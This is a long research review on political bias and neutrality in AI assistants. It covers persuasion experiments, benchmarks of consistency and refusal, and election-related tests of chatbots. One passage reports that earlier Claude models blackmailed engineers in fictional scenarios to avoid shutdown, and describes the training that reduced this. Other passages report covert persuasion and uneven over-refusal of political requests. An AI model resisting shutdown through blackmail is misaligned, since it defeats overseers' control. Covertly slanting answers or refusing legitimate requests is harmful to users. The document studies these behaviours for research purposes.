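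Preventing harm is the justification most easily stretched. Chinese survey respondents found corporal punishment easier to justify than Americans did. A developer might still have the assistant advise a Chinese parent against hitting a child, because the child could get hurt and has no say. The case is strong when the harm is direct and serious and falls on somebody who hasn't accepted the risk, but very weak if "harm" includes every bad consequence of a policy. Opponents of a wealth tax say that it destroys jobs and supporters say that inequality shortens lives, so either side could then demand an override.

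Some overrides rest on the developer's own politics. According to Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, xAI wanted Grok to be an "anti-woke" alternative to other models. Meta, by contrast, said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. People of any party could accept Meta's reason, at least in principle. A wish to promote one side gives users no reason to accept the model's answer unless they already agree. That wish might still be acceptable in a product that is open about it, as it is in a newspaper whose readers knowingly choose its editorial line, but it can't justify a hidden slant in an assistant presented as general-purpose.

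Developers can also present their political preferences as one of the other justifications, perhaps without noticing. A reasonable check is whether they apply the justification when it helps the other side. If a company follows the evidence on climate change, which mostly displeases the right, it should also follow the evidence on an economic question where the findings favor markets.

### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

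Hagendorff thinks that many complaints about left-leaning models are misguided, because developers can't remove the lean without giving up goals that nearly everybody supports. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and discrimination. These aims come from the values of preventing harm and treating people fairly, which are central to progressive morality.
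3. Honesty means following the best evidence. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest assistant will contradict the right more often.
4. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers leave out of their training goals.
5. A harmless and honest assistant must therefore lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against training for harmlessness and honesty.

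To connect harmlessness with left-wing policies, Hagendorff cites research that associates left-led governments with lower inequality, better public health and less military spending. He also cites research that associates left-leaning individuals with openness and reflective thinking.

Much of this fairly describes how developers train assistants today, but it doesn't show that the result is inevitable. One problem is that the meaning of "harmless" shifts during the argument. Developers train a model to avoid replies that hurt people, such as racist abuse, but a model can refuse to write racist abuse and still argue for low taxes or a large army. The research on governments is meant to connect the two meanings, but most of it is correlational, and places that elect left-wing governments differ from other places in many ways. Even if left-wing policies did improve health, people on the left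 and right would still disagree about how to weigh that against the policies' effects on growth or personal freedom.

People across the political spectrum care about harm and fairness but apply them differently. Many opponents of abortion consider it a grave harm to a child. Some people think a fair tax takes a larger share from the rich, while others think it is fair for people to keep what they earn. Training a model to "avoid harm" pushes it left on abortion only if the example answers or ratings already reflect a particular view of who can be harmed. That view is a choice made during training, and another developer could choose differently.

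Omitting loyalty, authority and sanctity is also a choice. Hagendorff writes that current work on alignment doesn't consider them, which explains a political lean but doesn't make it necessary. The omission is also incomplete. In experiments at Anthropic described in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated some of their training examples with instructions to respect established social norms and leave important decisions to humans. An AI system's deference to its overseers is quite different from a conservative's respect for tradition, but the experiments show that a developer can train for both harmlessness and a form of respect for authority.

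Hagendorff accepts that many studies of political bias use poor methods, but finds the number that report a left lean convincing. The lean is probably real, but that wouldn't show that honesty and harmlessness cause it. Models that learn from similar web text, and often from each other's output, would lean the same way whatever the cause. The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as its later versions before any post-training.

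Grok's near-neutral score on *PoliticsBench* looks like a counterexample to Hagendorff's argument. Hagendorff could reply that Grok must be less harmless or less honest than its competitors. To test that reply, researchers would have to measure harmlessness and honesty without using political positions as evidence of either. Otherwise no model could disprove the argument, since any model without a left lean would count as badly trained.

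Part of the argument still holds. An assistant that corrects false claims about vaccines will disagree more often with whichever party's voters believe them, and the developer shouldn't "balance" it by making it less accurate. So a measured distance from one party doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. But this reasoning justifies the lean only on individual questions where evidence or rights support the assistant's answer.

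### Whether honesty favors the left

Hagendorff cites one experiment to support the claim about honesty. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four sets of statements, which covered science, everyday facts, entities with Wikipedia pages, and questions designed to elicit falsehoods. They removed the few political examples from these sets. The resulting 12 models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

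In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements got a higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left. Hagendorff attributes this to truthful models acknowledging the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. Scientific facts alone can't establish that unions are good or that the death penalty is just, but the models leaned left about three and a half times as much on labor unions as on climate change, and they preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty.

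Fulay and colleagues checked whether the wording of the training statements caused the result by training a much simpler model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar pattern on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets, so they left the cause open. Pythia is one possible cause, because its pre-training text leans left and reward models can inherit values from their base models. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more like the true statements. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment is better evidence that training a model on one subject can affect its behavior on another than that the truth leans left.

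Lee and colleagues came closer to testing which political views are true. They started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raises or lowers another in a particular setting. Language models judged that interventionist and market-oriented views predicted different results in 1,056 cases. Two economics professors checked a sample of these judgments, and one accepted 94% and the other 98%. The published finding matched the interventionist prediction in 507 of the 1,056 cases, the market-oriented prediction in 371, and neither in the remaining 178. An honest assistant would therefore often have to side with the market-oriented view, though somewhat less often than with the interventionist one.

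Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the findings.

| | Interventionist view correct | Market view correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 507 | 371 |
| Average accuracy, closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average accuracy, all 20 models | 70.3% | 59.8% |

Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the interventionist view was correct. The gap was largest on health care, at 20 percentage points, and was only 1 point on trade. Lee and colleagues interpret the pattern as ideological bias.

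Much of the gap could arise without any ideology. Suppose a model knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest. When it guesses, it picks the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time, because that is how often the published findings come out that way. Its accuracy would be:

when the interventionist view is correct: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4%

when the market view is correct: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6%

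These are almost exactly the real averages. The calculation ignores the option of answering that an effect is absent or mixed, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that a model can have a gap of this size while leaning no further than the evidence does. Matching the questions for difficulty, as the researchers did, wouldn't remove a gap with this cause. More direct measures suggest that the excess lean is small. Of the models' answers that matched one side, 59.5% were interventionist, compared with 57.7% of the findings. The excess of interventionist errors over market-oriented ones was 2.3% of all errors in closed models and 7.3% in open ones.

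The models were wrong about 40% of the time when the market view was correct and 30% of the time when the interventionist view was correct, which leaves users worse off whatever the cause. A developer who trained a model to split its answers evenly between the two views would move it away from the findings as a whole. Improving the model's knowledge of particular studies would be better, because it would reduce both error rates.

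Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were 0.9 and 3.3 points more accurate when the market view was correct. Anthropic trains both models to be harmless and honest, so this kind of training doesn't force a model to favor intervention on economic questions. The benchmark can't show which side is right in general, because each answer rests on the result of an individual paper and the 58–42 split depends on which policies economists chose to study.

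### Paternalism

Even a correct override can seem disrespectful. Adults are entitled to reach their own conclusions, and a company that treats their opinions as errors to fix is acting like their guardian. This objection is weak when the user asks a factual question. Somebody who asks whether a vaccine is safe wants to know, and it would not be respectful to give them a false answer because most of their neighbors believe it.

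The case against correcting opinions is stronger when the assistant volunteers a correction or quietly slants an answer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. An assistant that tells the user "most people here disagree, and this is the evidence against them" is persuading. If it leaves the majority's best argument out of a summary without saying so, it is closer to manipulating, even if its conclusion is true.

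This reply assumes that users can inspect the reasons, but a large experiment suggests that they often can't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. A user can evaluate a short correction with one good source, but not 37 claims in 14 minutes. A developer who wants to respect users' judgment should therefore keep corrections brief as well as open.

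### How far models move opinion

How much influence overriding gives to a few companies depends partly on how persuasive their models are.

Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it in writing with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The table shows the average change compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

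| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI, average of two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters.

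Most of the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the fading probably happens early.

These conversations differ from ordinary use because the models had instructions to persuade and the people had agreed to a long discussion of one policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a slanted assistant by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert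 arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

One conversation that set out to persuade had roughly ten times the effect, in standard deviations, of two months of covert argument, most likely because people seldom bring up a given policy with a chatbot and a chatbot can't force them to. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. An earlier experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), supports this conclusion. Models instructed to argue for a side changed people's positions, but the same models had no detectable effect when they simply informed people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence so far of mass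 persuasion by AI outside experiments.

The 1-point figure could still understate a developer's influence. The covert chatbot argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. An override pushes every user toward the same answer, and a 1-point shift across an electorate would decide a close referendum. A developer might also override opinions on dozens of subjects over many years, but nobody has yet measured whether such small effects add up or fade before the next one.

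Persuasive power also differs between companies' models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

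Defenders of overriding can reply that a developer that leaves inherited opinions alone still has this power, because it chose the training text and its assistant passes on whatever lean the text contains. The two cases still aren't equal. An override lets a company choose which opinions to change, so it is a more precise tool for anyone who wants to misuse it. Publishing the list of overridden opinions, with the reason for each, would let outsiders see how the company uses overrides. Users can also learn some resistance, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even modest instruction helps.

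### Uniformity

If a chat model gives every user the same correction, a mistaken correction misleads all of them. Competition between assistants offers limited protection, because models from different companies tend to share training text and make similar errors.

Uniform answers help when the answer is right. Two patients in different cities who ask about the same drug interaction should get the same warning. On contested values, uniformity has a real drawback and no comparable benefit, since there is no error for everyone to avoid. The earlier example of a growing majority assumed that one user in ten adopts the assistant's opinion in each round. The covert experiment suggests that people change their opinions much more slowly in ordinary use, though a user who asks directly for a verdict on the policy may do so faster.

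Expert consensus falls between these cases because it is usually right but sometimes changes. An assistant can follow the consensus and still explain the strongest evidence against it to anyone who asks. Refusing to discuss that evidence would make a mistaken consensus harder to correct and give users who already distrust experts a reason to distrust the assistant too.

### Whether a correction carries over to new situations

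Overriding inherited opinions does little good if it works only on the questions used in training. The best evidence on this concerns misbehavior rather than opinions. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and Kutasov and colleagues compared ways to train them not to.

Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in scenarios much like those used to test it, but this reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations that hardly resembled the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior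 than models trained on test-like scenarios.

Training on documents about the model's intended values and stories about AI systems that behave well also cut the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%. In experiments with smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right tends to work better than demonstrations alone, though they don't fully understand the reason this works better.

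More recent experience at the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose methods generalized better than the obvious one, but who tested a limited set of scenarios and warn that other failures may remain.

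Nobody has shown that these methods work for political opinions, and experiments on opinions have had mixed results. When Jo trained a small model to match survey answers, its replies to open questions didn't noticeably change. But Liu and colleagues trained models on one group's answers and found that the models also moved toward that group on questions left out of the training.

A correction can therefore fail by spreading too little or too much. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to reject false claims about vaccines. If the training spreads too little, the assistant will answer a direct question correctly but repeat the false claim when a user asks for a leaflet or a short story. If it spreads too far, the assistant may also start to favor compulsory vaccination, although opinions on that depend on how much weight people give to personal freedom. Before releasing the assistant, the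 developer should check that the correction appears in the leaflet and that the assistant's answers about compulsory vaccination haven't changed.

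## The case for and against declining to take a side

Facts and rights can justify correcting some inherited opinions, but they don't settle whether a country should have a wealth tax. The usual argument for an assistant abstaining on such questions is that reasonable people disagree, so a company that serves people of every party has no good basis for choosing an answer for them. Critics reply that neutrality is impossible, and that an assistant that attempts it will be unhelpful or hide its bias. How serious these criticisms are depends on what the assistant does instead of giving an opinion.

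### Ways of abstaining

Suppose a user asks whether their country should have a wealth tax. An assistant that refuses will say that it doesn't discuss the subject. One that hedges will reply without committing itself, perhaps by saying that taxation is complicated and opinions differ. One that gives only facts might report which countries have such a tax and how much money it raises. An assistant can also withhold its own view while helping users argue for theirs, so that it writes a speech in favor of the tax for one user and a speech against it for another. (A range-of-views answer withholds the assistant's view too, but does much more than these.)

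Refusing to answer is the least useful way to decline to take a side, and it can do harm if, for example, a member of a minority wants to know their legal rights. Giving only facts is more useful, but the choice of facts can suggest a conclusion. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

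In writing tasks, current models mostly argue for whichever side the user chooses. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked six models for texts about Swedish policy proposals, the models refused 0.9% of the time. Depending on the model, 83% to 93% of the texts argued for a proposal when the prompt called it a good idea, and 97% to 99% argued against it when the prompt called it a bad idea. ChatGPT's rates were 83% and 98%, although most of its texts were balanced when the prompt didn't choose a side. Following such prompts is still a form of abstention, because the user chooses the side.

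### Neutrality of procedure, aim and effect

Political philosophers distinguish three senses of neutrality, and whether neutrality is possible depends on which one is meant. Neutrality of procedure means an assistant follows the same rules for every side, such as never recommending any party's candidate. Neutrality of aim means the developer doesn't intend to help any side. Neutrality of effect means the assistant leaves each side with as much support as it would otherwise have had.

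An assistant can be neutral in the first two senses but not the third. If it never recommends a party, a little-known new party may lose more than the governing party does, because voters might have discovered the new party through a recommendation. The developer could make an exception for small parties, but would then be treating parties differently.

John Rawls accepted a form of neutrality of aim for states, meaning that a state should do nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine, such as a religion, over another. But he thought neutrality of effect was impossible. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) recounts his reasoning that institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life attract followers, and that trying to counteract this is futile. For example, a school that teaches children about their civil rights may make it harder for a strict religious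 community to keep its young people, even if nobody intended that. A widely used chatbot is in a similar position, since almost any policy on political questions will help some causes more than others.

Joseph Raz also thought complete neutrality was unattainable, but he argued that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". This answers the simplest version of the criticism. An assistant that shifts an election by a tenth of a point is more neutral in effect than one that shifts it by five points, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

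Degrees of neutrality are hard to measure because any shift in support has to be compared with what people would have thought without the assistant. Nobody can observe whether those people would otherwise have read a newspaper, asked a friend or ignored the subject. Procedural neutrality is much easier to check, because a tester can change the party's name in a request and compare the replies.

### Eight approximations

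Fisher and colleagues build on Raz's idea by proposing eight ways to approximate neutrality. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to an assistant as a whole, and the last to all the assistants on the market. The researchers rated each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they see.

| Approximation | What it means | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
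| Refusal | The assistant doesn't answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It gives all the reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and says so | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | User control |
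| Reflective neutrality | It shares each user's bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the assistant's biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among assistants with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Refusal is the only approach rated as not useful. Some of the others stretch the meaning of neutrality. "Reflective neutrality" in particular is hard to tell apart from flattery, since the assistant agrees with whoever is asking.

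These ratings are the researchers' own judgments. Dai and Xiao describe Fisher and colleagues' paper as a test of nine models on 7,314 queries in which refusal achieved a safety score of 100%, but Fisher and colleagues didn't measure safety that way. The 100% may instead come from GPT-4o's refusal of all 30 harmful requests in their experiment.

That experiment classified how ten models, all now obsolete, responded to several kinds of question. On political opinions, nine of the ten gave several viewpoints in more than 90% of their answers. The exception, DeepSeek-R1, took a side without acknowledging it in 21% of its answers. Outright refusals, the form of abstention that critics find most frustrating, were almost nonexistent on these questions, even among these older models.

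### Silence and the middle position

Fisher and colleagues favor approximating neutrality but give several reasons why true neutrality is impossible. One is that doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. If a powerful country attacks a weak one, neighbors that stay out usually make the powerful country more likely to win. Similarly, an assistant that stays out of an argument about rent control may help keep the existing law in place.

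Declining to take a side isn't neutral in effect, because it can favor the stronger side, but that doesn't mean the assistant should take the weaker one. A developer would then have to decide which side is weaker and whether it deserves to win, and some movements are weak because few people find their ideas convincing. An assistant that doesn't take sides can still help anyone who asks for help writing an argument. This may even help the weaker side more, because a large party or company can already pay professional writers. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that refuses to provide information or help with political writing, since the people who lose most are those with nobody else to ask.

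Another objection is that the middle is also a position. This is a good criticism of an assistant that recommends compromises. If one side wants Sweden to adopt the euro now and the other wants it never to do so, an assistant that suggests adopting it in ten years is also taking a position. The objection doesn't apply to an assistant that only explains the arguments, because it hasn't recommended anything.

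Studies that place models on a political scale can hide the difference between declining to take a side and holding centrist opinions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the Swedish study, quotes Bruinsma as saying that models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. But ChatGPT's position there comes mostly from balanced texts rather than from agreement with a centrist party.

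### False balance

Balance can mislead when one side is wrong. A reply that gives equal space to climate scientists and to people who deny that humans are warming the planet makes the evidence look evenly divided. Critics call this false balance or "both-sidesism". An assistant can best avoid it by separating facts from values, saying plainly that humans are warming the planet but taking no side on a carbon tax.

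Models don't always distinguish contested questions from those that warrant a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues also asked their ten models about 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought warranted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered directly in only 8% of cases, gave several viewpoints in 69% and avoided the question in 17%. GPT-4o answered directly in 65%. If these figures are right, Claude was treating basic rights as an open debate. But another model labeled the responses, and two human raters agreed with its labels on these questions only 50% of the time on average, so the exact figures are unreliable.

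The declaration is also a harder case than climate change. It includes rights to social security and paid holidays, and people who accept its ban on slavery can reasonably disagree about whether a government must guarantee paid holidays. A model that answered directly on every article would therefore take sides on some contested questions.

### Deciding what is controversial

An assistant that abstains on controversial questions needs some way to identify them. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, notes that what counts as controversial depends on the population. Gun control divides Americans but is barely debated in Denmark. He uses a measure of disagreement from earlier research, which for a question with two answers is:

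contention = 4 × share in favor × share against

An even split gives 1, a 70–30 split gives 0.84, and a 90–10 split gives 0.36.

The formula makes the choice of population explicit, but someone still has to choose. Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters, and a law is favored by 95% of one party's supporters and 5% of the other's. Contention is 1 across the country but only 0.19 within each party. Supporters of both parties may think the question has an obvious answer and see an assistant's neutrality as a concession to extremists.

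Disagreement is also a poor guide to whether a question is open. If 30% of a country falsely believed that a vaccine causes infertility, contention would be 0.84, and an assistant that relied on this measure would stop correcting the error. A group could then make the assistant treat any fact as controversial by persuading enough people to deny it. A developer therefore has to consider the split in opinion, the evidence and people's basic rights, and the last two require judgment.

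Developers also cannot count on a model to recognize divisive questions without being trained to do so. Rystrøm compared the answers of Delphi, the system trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, with the opinions of visitors to an American voting advice website. Delphi was usually confident, and its uncertainty was unrelated to how much the visitors disagreed. Its answers were closer to Democrats' opinions than to those of visitors as a whole, and furthest from Republicans' opinions.

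Somebody has to decide which questions count as controversial, and the developer can at least do so in advance and publish the decision, as some companies now do in their rules on political topics. If the developer wrongly classifies a settled question as controversial, the mistake does less harm when the model gives the relevant facts instead of refusing to answer, because the user can still work out the answer from them.

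### Chatbots before the 2026 elections

Most current assistants decline to tell people how to vote. Before Spain's general election in November 2026, researchers from the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights asked six assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in four languages. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 82.2% of the 1,464 answers recommended no party, 7.7% offered several options ranked by the user's priorities, and 10.2% recommended a party directly. Grok recommended a party directly in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%, while Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1%.

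ChatGPT's figure had been above 43% in January. One of the researchers says the assistants are cautious because their providers want to avoid accusations of manipulation. If that explains the drop, a company can change its assistant's abstention rate within a few months and could presumably reverse the change just as quickly.

The center-left Socialists received the most recommendations (23.6%), ahead of the left-wing alliance Sumar (16.1%) and the conservative People's Party (15.7%). Eleven days later, *La IA vira cap a la dreta* (Carbonell, 2026) reported that assistants leaned toward the People's Party when they did recommend a party. The two articles may describe different rounds of testing. Each assistant answered 244 questions, so Grok and ChatGPT produced about 134 of the 149 answers that named a party in the first article. Its ranking of parties therefore mostly reflects those two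 products and is weak evidence about AI in general.

Those tests used the same questions for everyone, but people's own assistants may remember earlier conversations. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy studied this for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), just before the American midterm elections. In the study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races asked a set of political questions through their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. In one question, users told ChatGPT that the cost of living was their main concern and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favoring Democrats) to 3 (favoring Republicans).

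ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. But turning memory on moved its answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed to lie in what the answers emphasized, since their tone and sources hardly changed. These results are preliminary and the tilt is too small for a user to notice, but they show that an assistant that almost never endorses a candidate can still give people of different parties slightly different accounts of the same election.

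Models that abstain may consistently favor one party when they have to choose. *GPT elige demócratas, Grok elige republicanos* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the research lab Convovo required two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of them, and xAI's Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. A model with only a slight preference can choose the same party every time, so these figures don't measure how strong the preferences are. They are still a good argument for abstention, because if either model recommended a candidate to every user who asked, nearly all its recommendations could go to one party.

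Grok was also the exception in the Swedish study. Across the 107 issues, its positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other five models, while the others' averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. The largest gap was on whether health and education workers should have to report undocumented migrants. On a scale from −2 to 2, Grok scored 1.22 and the other models averaged −0.03. Grok was also more favorable to deporting people for minor offenses and to life sentences for teenagers. It doesn't simply support whatever the prompt proposes, since it opposed a third legal gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, points out in the press release that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views.

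### Prompts that assume opposite views

A neutral assistant should stay neutral when the user's wording favors one side. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested something close to this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes that they are a necessary and beneficial part of development. A judge model rates how far the two replies agree, from −2 to 2, and the benchmark converts the average into a score from 0 to 100:

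consistency = (average agreement + 2) × 100 ÷ 4

Two refusals count as complete agreement, and a single refusal counts as 0, the midpoint of the scale.

| Model | Consistency | Refused one prompt | Refused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| GLM-4.5 Air (base model) | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0% |

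Under this scoring, about 30 of Claude Haiku 3.5's 69 points came from refusals, but only 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 68 did. So a model can be consistent without refusing often, although in 15% of pairs Sonnet 4 also answered both prompts by saying it lacked enough information. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The low scores of the GPT models don't necessarily mean that they were biased. An assistant that argues either side on request and one that refuses both requests are both procedurally neutral, since each treats the two sides alike, yet the first would score close to 0 and the second would score 100. The benchmark measures whether a model keeps to one position, so an assistant that always defended the same party would do well on it.

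Still, the low scores point to a problem, because the prompts are questions about the model's own beliefs. If it tells one user that it considers sweatshops harmful and another that it considers them beneficial, at least one user gets a false impression of its view. The model could avoid this by writing the argument each user wants while making clear that the argument is not its own opinion.

### Even-handedness across countries

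An assistant can also be biased in which requests it refuses, even if the answers it gives are unbiased. If it refuses 30% of requests to criticize one party and 10% of requests to criticize a rival, it gives the first party more protection, though no single refusal is partisan. Researchers have to compare refusals across many similar requests to find this kind of bias.

The clearest evidence of uneven refusals concerns governments. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. (The board independently reviews Meta's content decisions.) The requests came from Australia, so laws restricting political criticism in other countries gave the models little reason to refuse. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism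 and 34% about countries that restrict it. For example, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not the king of Thailand or China's leader.

The models' explanations did not help identify the cause. Some described a policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models then wrote such criticism of leaders in freer countries. The researchers couldn't tell whether the pattern came from the training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. The training text is a plausible source because laws against criticism also keep that criticism out of the text.

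Sympathy for repressive governments seems less likely. When the models gave an opinion on whether people should support a government, they were more likely to say yes for freer countries. They were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but usually because of the danger to protesters.

A Thai user could go to prison for distributing a flyer against the king, so it is reasonable to worry about an assistant writing one. But refusing gives the most protection to governments that already silence their critics, which makes this the strongest example of abstention favoring the powerful. The assistant could write the flyer and include a warning about Thai law, so users can judge the risk for themselves.

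## Setting out the range of views

An assistant can withhold its own opinion on a wealth tax and still explain what other people think about the tax and why. Sorensen and colleagues call this kind of range-of-views answer Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

If the brother and sister ask about caring for their mother at home, a range-of-views answer would give both of them the cases for and against a duty to care for her, and positions in between, such as that it depends on what she wants. An assistant that reflected public opinion would give each of them only one view, and they would learn nothing from one that refused to answer. The share of the public that holds each view matters a great deal to a policy of reflection, but a range-of-views answer need not mention it.

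Post-training may already push models toward setting out a range of views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reexamined the loss of variety after post-training and found that post-trained models often give longer answers that combine what a base model would spread over several answers. Some of the lost variety may therefore reappear inside a single answer, though this doesn't show that the answer includes most of the views people hold.

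### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for a range-of-views answer:

coverage = views that appear in the answer and that people hold ÷ all views that people hold

validity = views that appear in the answer and that people hold ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose the public holds five distinct views on a wealth tax. A short answer gives only three of them, so its coverage is 60% and its validity is 100%. A longer answer presents eight views, but people hold only four of them, so its coverage is 80% and its validity is 50%. The longer answer has better coverage, but a reader can't tell which four views are invented. Both measures require somebody to decide when two differently worded statements express the same view.

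### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans, roughly representative of the country in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and chose 60 questions, 15 on political subjects such as tariffs and gun control and 45 on matters such as religion, work and relationships. For each of three questions, each participant wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and voted on at least ten statements by other people.

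The researchers grouped participants who had voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. An answer covers a view if the group holding it gives the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of views its answers cover, averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each group by its size. The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for differences between questions.

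| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions | All 60, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
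| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

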